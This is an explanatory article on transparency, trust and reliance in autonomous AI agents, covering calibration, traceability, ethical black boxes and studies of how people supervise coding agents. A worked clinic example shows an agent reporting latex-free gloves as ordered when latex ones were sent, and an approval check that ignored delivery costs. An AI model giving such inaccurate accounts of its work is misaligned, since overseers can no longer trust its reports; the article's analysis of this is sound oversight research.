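# Transparency and human trust in autonomous AI: why people need to understand agents, and how much explanation is enough

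## What trust, autonomy and transparency mean

In the study of artificial intelligence, transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a system is, what it did and why. It has become a practical concern because people now give whole tasks to AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, and then have to decide how much to rely on the results. Information about the agent can help them decide, but it may not, even when all of it is accurate.

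*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who uses an agent to plan a class trip to an aquarium. The teacher asks what tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine, mentioning the ages because child tickets are probably cheaper. The agent returns a price. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, sees that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On the day of the trip, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that all the pupils were residents of the state.

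The price was correct for the request as the teacher had worded it, which makes it what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a "task-valid" result. It was not "user-valid", which also requires a result to fit the circumstances and preferences of the person who asked.

The software in the story is an autonomous agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through several steps and chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Autonomy in this sense does not imply consciousness or free will, and it comes in degrees. The teacher approved the purchase but not the choice of ticket category. The agent would have been more autonomous if it had bought the tickets without waiting for approval.

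Trust is an attitude held by the teacher, who expects the agent to help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the teacher could be harmed. Both conditions matter. Someone who already knows the price does not need to trust the agent about it, and someone who asks out of idle curiosity has nothing at stake. Trustworthiness is how far the agent deserves that trust, regardless of what anyone believes, and it varies from task to task. This agent was trustworthy at reading price lists but less so at buying for this class, because it lacked a fact that the teacher knew, and it did not ask.

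Reliance is whether the teacher accepts, checks or overrides the agent's work. Accepting work that is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting work that is right is under-reliance. By that definition the teacher over-relied, despite checking the work. The term describes a mismatch between what a person did and how good the work was. It doesn't imply blame, since even a careful person can over-rely.

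Transparency also differs from explanation. The teacher's agent was fairly transparent, since it left a trace (a step-by-step record of its reasoning, actions and results) that the teacher could open and read. But it did not give the teacher an explanation, which is an account of why the agent acted as it did, given to a particular person. If the agent had said "I used the resident rate because you did not say where the pupils live", it would probably have saved the school the surcharge. An agent can keep a full log without explaining anything, and it can also give a fluent but false explanation, which leaves the person with less transparency than before.

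### How delegating a task differs from reading an answer

A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to decide what to do next. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues contrast this conversational pattern with delegating multi-step tasks to tools that can search files, run commands and create or change documents on their own.

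The number of steps matters because an early choice affects everything after it. Once the agent has picked the resident rate, the total will be wrong for this class even if every later step is correct. Ordinary mistakes also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so this calculation overstates the problem, but a person reading only the final result cannot tell whether any errors went uncorrected.

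An agent's unstated choices are harder to deal with than its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues borrow a phrase from statistics, the "garden of forking paths", which refers to the many defensible ways of analysing the same data. A delegated task branches in the same way, and ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 paths. The trace records the path the agent took but need not mention the others, so a reviewer has to notice a decision they never thought to specify and work out what the alternatives were. The teacher who reads "adult: 6, youth: 50", for example, sees nothing wrong.

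People specify what they expect to matter. The teacher gave the pupils' ages, but could have known to mention where they live only by already knowing how the aquarium sets its prices, which was part of what the agent was there to find out, so the omission was not simply careless. A more capable agent would not remove the difficulty, since even one that always returned a task-valid answer could return the wrong one for this school. The agent could stop and ask, but asking about every such choice would give back much of the work the person had hoped to hand over. It could also guess from what it knows of the user, but it would sometimes lack the relevant fact.

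A wrong answer on a screen does no damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent may have spent the money or sent the message before anyone looks. The aquarium case is mild because the teacher saw an estimate first. That chance to check is easy to lose. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities", which have no obvious point at which the work is finished and ready for review. People who manage several agents also have less attention for each one, and Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more at once at some point each week.

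Tens of millions of people use AI agents every week, but the share of the public that does so is uncertain. OpenAI's agents ChatGPT Work and Codex had over 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the more than 1.2 billion who used ChatGPT as a whole, though the number of active Codex users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reports that 68% of 2,026 American adults surveyed by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, said they use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. But when Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled American adults in May, only 65% had used a large language model of any kind in the past week. Many of SEON's respondents were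 probably counting ordinary chatbots as agents, so its figure is not a safe estimate of agent use.

### Four forms of transparency

Researchers have not agreed on what a transparent system has to reveal. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, found several definitions in use. The robotics principles of the EPSRC, a British research funding council, treat transparency as the absence of deception: designers should not use a robot's appearance to exploit vulnerable users, and robots' "machine nature should be transparent". For other researchers, a transparent system reports how often it errs in a given setting, or alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. Theodorou and colleagues thought all these definitions too narrow. They proposed that a user should be able to ask a robot at any time about its capabilities,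 its goals and its progress towards them, its sensor readings, its reliability and any unexpected events.

That is a demanding list, but the aquarium agent could have satisfied most of it without the teacher learning anything useful. Nothing unexpected happened. A short statement of the agent's goal would have been "find the price of 56 tickets", and only a much more detailed one would have included the word "resident".

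A broader scheme comes from the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition appeared in 2019. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, and this document sets out general principles for autonomous systems, among them that people should always be able to discover the basis of a particular decision. Its chapter on building values into machines names four ways in which a system can be transparent. Applied to the teacher's agent, they come to this:

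- Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through recorded steps, and to follow a requirement forward into the finished system. At which step did the resident rate enter the total?
- Verifiability is the ability of someone other than the agent to check a claim about it. Can the school's finance office confirm the price without taking the agent's word for it?
- Non-deception means giving no false impression of what the agent is, can do or has done. Did the agent present a price for a class of residents as the price for this class?
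- Intelligibility is the property of being understandable, in ordinary terms, to the person concerned. Could a teacher who has never read a software log learn from the agent that children from out of state pay more?

The original list had a narrower purpose, since the chapter deals with systems that have social and moral norms built into them. It presents the four forms as examples from a wide range, not a complete list. Traceability there mainly concerns the engineering process. An inspector should be able to see which norms the developers implemented, for which contexts, and how the system resolves conflicts between them. Verifiability covers mathematical proof that the system's decisions match the required norms, with a log for later inspection where the system cannot explain every step.

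The third item in the IEEE's list is "honest design", a term from the German industrial designer Dieter Rams for products that do not look more powerful or valuable than they are. The IEEE Global Initiative had in mind machines such as a robot that displays an emotion when nothing in its internal state corresponds to it. An agent that books tickets has no face and creates impressions mostly through what it writes about its own work, so the wider term "non-deception", which is closer to the British principle, suits it better.

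The four forms do not always occur together, as the aquarium case shows. The teacher verified that the agent's figure matched the website, but nobody had stated the claim that needed checking, which was that the school would owe this amount. People can only verify claims that someone has put forward, so verification depends on the agent being candid and intelligible about what it is claiming. It is less clear whether the agent deceived the teacher. It said nothing false, but by saying "tickets for your class cost this much", it encouraged a belief that it had no grounds for.

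Even the IEEE says in the same chapter that showing everything to everyone can be unwise, as with the programs that protect a system from hackers. It also says that a user, an engineer and a lawyer may each need a different level of transparency.

### Trust, understanding and correct reliance

Designers often say that transparency "builds trust", but the phrase conflates three outcomes that experiments measure differently: people may report more trust in an agent, understand it better, or rely on it when they should and not when they shouldn't.

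Researchers measure stated trust with questionnaires. It is easy to collect but, by itself, is weak evidence of how people behave. In the SEON survey, 68% of respondents said they used agents weekly, yet 50% said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card to complete a purchase they had requested. The share was 65% among Boomers and 34% among Millennials. Some of the gap between use and comfort may come from the survey itself, since the first question covered any personal task and the second only payments, and SEON sells fraud prevention, so it benefits from this worry. Still, a person can reasonably use an agent every week and not trust it with money.

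Testing understanding means asking people to show what they know. A researcher might ask the teacher what the agent did, what it would do with a different request, or which facts would change the price. The teacher would have failed the last question. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a poor substitute, because the teacher would have said yes after reading the trace.

Reliance shows in what people do. One common measure is the Weight of Advice, which compares a person's estimate before and after seeing the agent's:

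Weight of Advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (agent's estimate − initial estimate)

Suppose the teacher expects the trip to cost $600, the agent estimates $500, and the teacher settles on $520. The weight is (520 − 600) / (500 − 600), or 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the teacher ignored the agent and 1 means the teacher adopted its figure. To judge whether a weight of 0.8 was wise, a researcher also needs to know how good the advice was. This is why Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people with results from the extreme ends of the defensible range. They found that people over-relied less when they also saw paths the agent had not taken.

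When people can only accept or reject an agent's results, a study of correct reliance has to include cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong, and report the two separately. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a person who accepts everything will also be right 80% of the time, despite never catching an error. A second person who rejects half of the wrong results and a quarter of the right ones is paying more attention, but is right only 70% of the time, accepting good work in 60% of all cases and rejecting bad work in 10%. The second person has still done better if rejected work is easy to redo and accepted errors do serious harm, while the first has done better if the work is hard to redo and the errors are trivial.

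An interface can move these outcomes in opposite directions. If the aquarium agent had shown the web page it used and every line of its arithmetic, the teacher would have trusted it more and better understood how it reached the total, but would still have bought the wrong tickets. A one-line warning that the price applied only to state residents might have reduced the teacher's confidence in the agent, but the school would have paid the right price.

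## Why people need to understand and predict an agent

A warning like the one about resident prices helps because it changes what a person expects an agent to do. For decades before AI agents existed, psychologists and engineers studied this process by watching people in charge of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers.

### How trust forms

Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that people rely on trust because they cannot follow everything a complicated machine does. A pilot, for example, decides whether to leave the autopilot on without checking its calculations. Other factors also affect whether people use a machine. Someone may trust it but have no time to set it up, or doubt it but use it anyway because they have too much else to do.

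People base their trust in an agent on information about its performance, process and purpose. Suppose an office worker uses an agent to enter suppliers' invoices into the accounts. Performance is what the agent does and has done, such as the share of invoices it entered correctly last month. Process is how it works. For example, it might take the amount due from the last page and compare it with the purchase order. Purpose is why its developer built it, perhaps to handle domestic invoices in a single currency.

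Each kind of information helps a person guess at the others. A worker who knows that the developer designed the agent for domestic invoices has reason to be careful with an invoice from Japan, even if the agent has never failed on one. Someone who knows only the agent's record can't tell whether its first mistake is a fluke or the start of a pattern. But if the worker knows that the agent reads the last page, and that this supplier put last year's balance there, the worker can understand the mistake and keep giving the agent ordinary invoices. Lee and See report that trust is more robust when it is based on several kinds of information instead of one.

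Lee and See also warn that supplying the information is not enough. People seldom calculate how much to trust a machine. They go partly by what kind of thing it appears to be and partly by how it makes them feel, and Lee and See consider feeling the most powerful influence. In one experiment they describe, operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose initially trusted it highly. An agent that writes like a competent accountant probably gets some of the trust people give competent accountants.

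Trusting a machine too much or too little leads to failures that Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which results in poor monitoring or bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a good detector can produce many of them. Suppose a monitor catches every fraudulent invoice and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, then 1,000 invoices will set off about 50 false alarms and one true alarm. A worker who learns to ignore the alarm is responding reasonably to experience, but will ignore the true alarm too. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers, who often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. They use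 a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to the effect on the people left in charge. They point out that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so a user who relies too much on automation may be coping with a badly designed job.

### A user who is right on average

Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. A person can be well calibrated on average and still trust the machine too much on some kinds of task and too little on all the others.

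Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices. Eighty are routine, and it enters 78 of them correctly. Twenty are unusual, with foreign currencies, part-payments or credit notes, and it enters 12 of those correctly. The worker has seen only the total, 90 correct out of 100, and assumes the agent has a 90% chance of entering any given invoice correctly.

| Invoices | Agent is right | Worker expects | Worker's trust is |
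|---|---|---|---|
| 80 routine | 97.5% | 90% | 7.5 points too low |
| 20 unusual | 60% | 90% | 30 points too high |
| All 100 | 90% | 90% | correct |

The worker has time to check ten invoices and, with no reason to prefer any of them, picks them at random. On average, the worker checks eight routine invoices and two unusual ones, and finds one of the agent's ten mistakes. The worker is under-relying on the agent for routine entries, where eight checks catch an average of 0.2 errors, and over-relying on it for unusual ones, where about seven wrong entries go through. Checking ten unusual invoices instead would have caught an average of four mistakes.

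Lee and See have two further terms that describe this failure. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The worker's trust has no resolution, because it stays the same while the agent's accuracy varies by 37.5 points. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With more functional specificity, the worker would trust the agent on purchase orders and doubt it on credit notes. With more temporal specificity, the worker would become more careful on the day the developer replaced the underlying model, or when a large supplier changed the layout of its invoices.

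Separate accuracy figures for routine and unusual invoices would help the worker, whose overall figure is already correct, but only if the worker can tell which kind is on the screen. That can be difficult. The teacher, for example, thought buying aquarium tickets was a routine task. Information about process helps here, since a worker who knows that the agent reads the last page can pick out the invoices it is likely to get wrong. Information about purpose also helps, though more crudely, by showing that the developer did not plan for foreign invoices.

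Even the separate figures can be imprecise, since 12 successes in only 20 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of invoices as much as on the agent. If the firm starts trading abroad and half its invoices become unusual, the agent will be right less than 79% of the time, even though it hasn't changed.

### What else people need the information for

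Someone in charge of a machine also has to be able to step in in time. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening. American investigators found that the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose and that the system had carried on by estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The system's good record gave the crew some reason to trust it, but they needed to notice that it had changed how it worked out the ship's position.

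Prediction can be as useful as understanding for deciding when to take over from an agent. A navigator who expects to pass a buoy at four o'clock and doesn't has a reason to take over, even before learning that the cause is a faulty antenna cable. Similarly, a user who expects an agent to open two files and sees it open 40 has a reason to step in.

Other failures concern norms. An agent that arranges meetings might tell a supplier that a colleague is unavailable because of a medical appointment. The colleague can object, but to prevent it from happening again, somebody has to find out what rule the agent was following. The agent may treat everything in a calendar as public, or it may keep medical details from customers but not from suppliers, and each rule would need a different correction. The IEEE wants inspectors to be able to see which norms developers have implemented, which would help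 them identify the rule.

Finding the cause of a failure can require much more detail. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Its software adjusted the aircraft's angle in flight and relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. An engineer could not work out what to repair just from being told that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. The engineer needs to know that a single faulty sensor could bring the plane down.

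People also need to understand what an agent did to decide who should answer for the damage. If the aquarium agent read the non-resident price and ignored it, the fault lies mostly with its developer. If the website hid that price until the last page, the aquarium deserves some of the blame. The teacher approved the purchase, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Looks Fine to Me* that a final approval step does not establish meaningful responsibility. People can remain formally responsible for work they understand too little to judge.

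### Whether proven reliability is enough

Medicine suggests that people can reasonably rely on something without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Trials can show that a treatment works without showing why. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

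If the same holds for software, a hospital puts patients at risk for the sake of an explanation when it rejects an accurate but opaque system in favour of a less accurate one that doctors can follow. Critics have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They argue that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them, and an accurate system does not help patients if clinicians don't use it. This shows that interpretability can be worth some loss of accuracy in practice, though it does not by itself show that the clinicians' preference is wise. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, makes the stronger claim that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate as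 a team.

A system can also be reliable for one use and unsafe for another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A program could rightly use the pattern to predict deaths under existing practice, but if it used the pattern to decide whom to admit, it would turn away some of the people in most danger. A high score on the old records would not show whether the model was safe to use for admissions.

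People who put reliability first can accept this, and they would restrict each system to the exact task it has been tested on. That works well for a program that reads one kind of scan, but much less well for an autonomous agent, because people value agents partly for taking on untested tasks.

A track record is evidence about cases like those in the record. If an agent has completed 300 tasks without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 1%, but only if the next task comes from the same pool. For the ten-thousandth routine invoice, the record is probably enough, and an explanation would add little. For the first invoice in yen, that calculation doesn't apply, and the worker has to reason from what the agent was built for and how it works. That reasoning may be wrong, as the surgeons' was, so the worker should treat it as a guess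 and check the result.

### Whether machines face a double standard

People are not very transparent either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that nobody applies to people. A loan officer may form a view of an applicant within seconds because of a good suit, and later offer a more respectable reason in good faith. Nobody asks to inspect the brain processes behind the decision. Yet a British House of Lords committee recommended in 2018 that regulators should be able to require more transparent forms of AI in some fields, even if these might be less powerful and accurate.

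The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain behaviour. An observer can explain a chess computer's move through the physics of its circuits or the design of its program. The observer can also treat the computer as if it had beliefs and aims, for example by saying that it moved the rook to protect the king. Dennett called this the intentional stance. People justify their own actions this way, usually in a few sentences that give the deciding reason. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should take the same form. They support a right to an explanation that does not require disclosing the machine's inner workings. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, doubt even the general right, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

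Günther and Kasirzadeh offer Flight 610 as a counterexample, since an account of the software's "beliefs" leaves out the design fault. They add that engineers can often examine and change a program in ways that nobody can examine or change a brain. In their view, a higher standard is the reasonable default because people who control a design are more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. Zerilli has since examined when an explanation must go deeper than the intentional stance.

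Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Hill is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but sees a problem in what stays hidden. The hidden part of human decision-making evolved slowly and is much the same from one person to the next. AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different goals, so experience with people is a poor guide to what an AI system might do.

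People need to understand an agent to predict what it will do in situations its track record does not cover. Suppose a clerk who has done the job well for ten years receives an invoice for four million dollars from a firm nobody has heard of. The clerk will almost certainly ask somebody before paying, and a manager can predict this without having seen it happen. An agent with an equally good record might ask or might pay, and the manager cannot tell which from the record alone.

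Hill judges people generously, given how much fraud and prejudice their hidden motives have produced. Copies of one version of an agent are also more uniform than any group of clerks, because they all share the same faults. But this helps people predict the agent only after someone has found those faults, and developers may replace the version soon afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues still seem right about what most users want. The teacher needed one sentence about residents, and a diagram of the agent's neural network would have been useless. The higher standard matters more to the people who test agents and investigate accidents.

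### Trustworthiness and control

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 BBC Reith Lectures were called *A Question of Trust*, argues that people should trust only the trustworthy. An institution that wants trust should therefore first deserve it and then give others the means to judge whether it does. In her view, it is a mistake to aim for more trust. For example, a friendlier display that raised the invoice worker's trust to 95% for every entry would speed up the routine entries but let even more of the bad ones through.

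O'Neill's argument counts against information meant to reassure people, but it allows for transparency. People need evidence to tell who deserves their trust, and they must be able to assess it, so publishing a thousand pages of logs would not help the teacher.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford question how much disclosure achieves. They argue that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that someone who understands it may still have no power to change it. For example, a user might see in an agent's trace that it is about to message the wrong person, but have no way to stop the message.

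This is a sound objection to relying on transparency alone. An agent also needs a stop button, permissions that the user can change, and a developer who has to answer complaints. Those controls still depend on information, since a user has to know when to press the stop button.

### How people supervise agents in practice

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to approve fewer of its steps in advance and interrupt it more. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code users approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of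 turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, and argues that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action. This reading is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and some may turn on automatic approval because they are tired of the prompts. Most of these sessions involved software, which people can run and test. Legal or medical work may be harder to supervise this way.

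In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments. For agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person had some involvement in 87% of individual actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

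None of this shows whether people stepped in when they should have. An interruption rate leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to that question by examining the outcomes of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Among sessions that ran into trouble, those with users who knew the subject well reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison is weakened by the way expertise was measured. Claude rated it from the transcript, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so catching an error would itself have made someone look more expert.

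Researchers can plant errors in a laboratory task and count how many go unnoticed. Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI, several of whom recognised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was doing well. Another recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

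The researchers then had 36 people who knew Python each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the study has results. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one, so it had very little resolution.

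In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of these they took only a generic step, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its code. One task called for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant could have exposed the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases but failed to recognise it in five of them. Those five cases are small-scale examples of the gap Ananny and Crawford describe between seeing and knowing.

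More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's picture of experienced users as watchful supervisors, but both findings may be true. People who use agents a great deal may get better at noticing visible faults, which prompt them to interrupt, without getting better at finding silent ones.

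Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They improved mainly because they aimed their checks better and understood the results, while their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure may also have made them more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the study does not give a general rate at which people miss errors.

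Dissanayake and colleagues propose that agents show people what a passed check establishes and which requirements it leaves untested. They have not yet tried this, but it would give users deciding whether to look again the kind of breakdown that the invoice worker lacked.

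## Traceability: reconstructing what an agent did

Even careful supervisors miss faults, and somebody then has to work out what the agent did. Traceability lets an investigator work back from the outcome and an inspector work forward from a requirement. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes a definition from the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 that covers both. The standard defines traceability as how far people can link things such as requirements, system parts and tests, especially where one leads to another.

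### A trace of a purchase

Suppose a clinic has an agent that buys supplies, and a rule that a manager must approve any purchase over $500. A receptionist asks the agent for latex-free gloves because a nurse has an allergy. On Thursday, 40 boxes of latex gloves arrive. The agent's trace reads:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Version | Model 4.1; purchasing instructions of 3 March; ordering tool 2.0 |
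| 2. Instruction | Order 40 boxes of latex-free gloves, size medium, to arrive by Friday |
| 3. Input | Supplier's catalogue: N-21 nitrile, $12 a box, arrives Thursday; V-08 vinyl, $9 a box, arrives Monday |
| 4. Options | Chose N-21; rejected V-08 because it would arrive too late |
| 5. Permission | Limit without approval $500; goods cost $480; no approval needed |
| 6. Action | Ordered 40 boxes of N-21; express delivery $35; substitutes allowed |
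| 7. Tool result | Order accepted; sending 40 boxes of L-20 |
| 8. Message | "I have ordered 40 boxes of latex-free gloves" |

An investigator would read this from the bottom up. The message in entry 8 is misleading. Entry 7 shows that the supplier sent L-20, a latex glove, in place of N-21, which it could do because the order in entry 6 allowed substitutes. Entries 2 to 4 all concern the right gloves, so the fault entered at entry 6. The agent missed a chance to catch it at entry 7, when the product code changed. To test this diagnosis, the investigator could rerun the task from entry 6 with substitutes turned off, using a test copy of the supplier's system. Because a language model's output can vary from run to run, the investigator would need several reruns to be confident.

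Each entry helps the investigator narrow down what went wrong. Without the tool result, the investigator could not tell whether the agent ordered the wrong gloves or the supplier sent them. Without the options the agent considered, the investigator could not tell whether it overlooked the vinyl gloves or rejected them. If the same request went smoothly last month, the investigator can use the version to look for what has changed since.

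Forward tracing turns up a different fault. An inspector starts with the clinic's $500 rule, finds the check that enforces it, and sees that the check counts the price of the goods but not delivery. This order cost $515 with delivery, so a manager should have seen it. Someone investigating the gloves might have missed this fault, since the delivery charge had nothing to do with the latex. The IEEE Global Initiative adds that tracing requirements through the engineering process can reveal biases that developers built in by accident.

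The permission in entry 5 has another weakness. Azarang argues that when a company releases an AI system, the approval has to cover the exact thing released. By the same standard, this permission covered N-21 but not L-20.

### The ethical black box

Air accident investigators have long used flight data recorders, which came into use on larger aircraft in 1958 and now record more than 1,000 parameters on modern models. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor readings and relevant parts of the system's internal state. They argued that investigators need such a record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one.

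*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for recording a robot's data. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes working versions for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. The box stamps each record with the date and time, and overwrites the oldest records when it is full. It also adds a checksum, a number computed from the record's contents that reveals accidental damage. The draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, so a person could alter a record and compute a new checksum to match.

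Every field in the robot's operational record is optional except for bookkeeping such as the time and the checksum. Even the robot's decision and the reason for it are optional, so a robot could follow the draft by logging the position of every motor but never why it moved. Yet reasons were central to the original idea. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a log of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that applies explicit rules, because its software can log each step as it applies them. But a language-model agent writes its own account of its reasons, which may leave out what actually drove the choice.

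The right length of recording also depends on the system. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. Those lengths suit crashes, which people notice at once. But the *Royal Majesty* ran aground more than a day after its navigation system lost the GPS signal, and by then a 17-hour recorder would have overwritten the data from that moment. Nobody noticed the teacher's mistake with the aquarium tickets until the day of the trip, so an agent's log may have to last for weeks.

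### What current agents record

Language-model agents can already produce much of what the clinic's trace contains. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the subject and describes traces that include instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations, messages between agents and final answers.

A list of events leaves out how the events are related. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what happened, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports the outcome. Suppose the supplier's page had said that N-21 was its most popular glove. That might have influenced the agent's choice, but it would not be evidence that the gloves were latex-free. Wang and colleagues propose recording a run as a graph with labelled links that show, for example, whether a document supports or contradicts a claim.

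Version records are less reliable than they look, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and settings, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. The safest way to identify the combination is with a digest, a short code computed from the contents that changes whenever they do. Azarang read the public documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build software or run models and agents, and found none that records such a digest for the whole combination by default. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents instead use version numbers, with labels that people can later move to a different version.

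Azarang also describes a company's release process in which the identity field was empty in all 14 evidence records. The only surviving identifier was the same for two different releases. The survey describes only what customers can expect without extra work, since a platform may record more than its documentation mentions and a company can add its own digests.

### Finding a decision in a long trace

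Eight entries are easy to read, but real runs are much longer. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily, and whose runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another discovered that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

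The trace may well have contained both mistakes, since they were in code the agent wrote, but nothing marked them as decisions. An agent can list the options it considered only if it noticed that it had a choice. The clinic has the same problem, because the trace doesn't show whether the agent chose "Substitutes allowed" or it was the default on the supplier's order form.

Suh and colleagues built Atlas to make an agent's decisions easier to find. It displays a run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and the user can follow links from a result to the step that produced it. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes, producing about 170 items per run, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Each researcher then had 20 minutes per run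 to review one in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer.

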